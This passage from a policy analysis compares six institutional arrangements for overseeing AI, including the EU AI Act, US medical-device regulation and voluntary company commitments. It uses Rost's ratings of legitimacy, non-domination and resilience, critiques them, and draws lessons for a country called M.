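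Public acceptance is also an imperfect guide to whether a government has the right to rule. Abiri cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that people saw policies as more legitimate when they took the form of law. This held even for policies as controversial as online censorship, and without independent courts or guaranteed rights. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. A government can therefore gain some acceptance just by putting its decisions into a law, even if the public had no part in writing it.

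### Comparing the institutions that oversee AI

Rost compared six oversight arrangements, including a nuclear inspection system that people often propose as a model for AI, and rated each on six qualities as strong, adequate, strained or failing. Legitimacy here is normative and depends on whether an arrangement gives reasons that the people subject to it could reasonably accept. Non-domination means people can effectively contest decisions that affect them, and resilience means the arrangement keeps working under stress.

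| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Non-domination | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-scoring tools in American criminal sentencing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| American regulation of medical devices that use AI | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strained | Adequate |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Strained | Strained | Strained |
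| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Failing |

Rost concludes that legitimacy and non-domination are under more consistent strain than resilience. Rost suggests this is because people can't judge the reasons for a decision, or contest it, unless they understand roughly what the AI system is doing, which becomes harder as systems become more capable than their overseers. But a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system. Better institutions may therefore improve resilience more easily than legitimacy.

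The explanation is plausible, but the ratings support it only modestly. Legitimacy is strained or failing in four of the six cases and resilience in three, so changing one rating could remove the difference. For medical devices, resilience is rated worse than legitimacy. Non-domination is strained or failing in five cases, which is a clearer result.

Rost also acknowledges that one person designed the framework and gave all the ratings, and that six cases can't establish what causes the strain. Rost adds that the companies' voluntary commitments cover the most capable systems but are also the weakest form of oversight, so the strain might come from either the systems' capability or the weak oversight. Rost therefore offers the pattern as a hypothesis for other researchers to test.

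The individual cases are more useful to M than the overall pattern. The EU's AI Act had the strongest democratic authorisation of the six, but Rost still rated its legitimacy as strained, partly because standards bodies turn words like "fairness" into technical specifications without comparable authorisation. Britain's institute began with a ministerial decision instead of a law, and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months.

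The American medical regulator did better. It has powers set out in law, holds public advisory meetings and can recall unsafe devices. M could give its own health regulator similar powers over the AI systems its hospitals buy.
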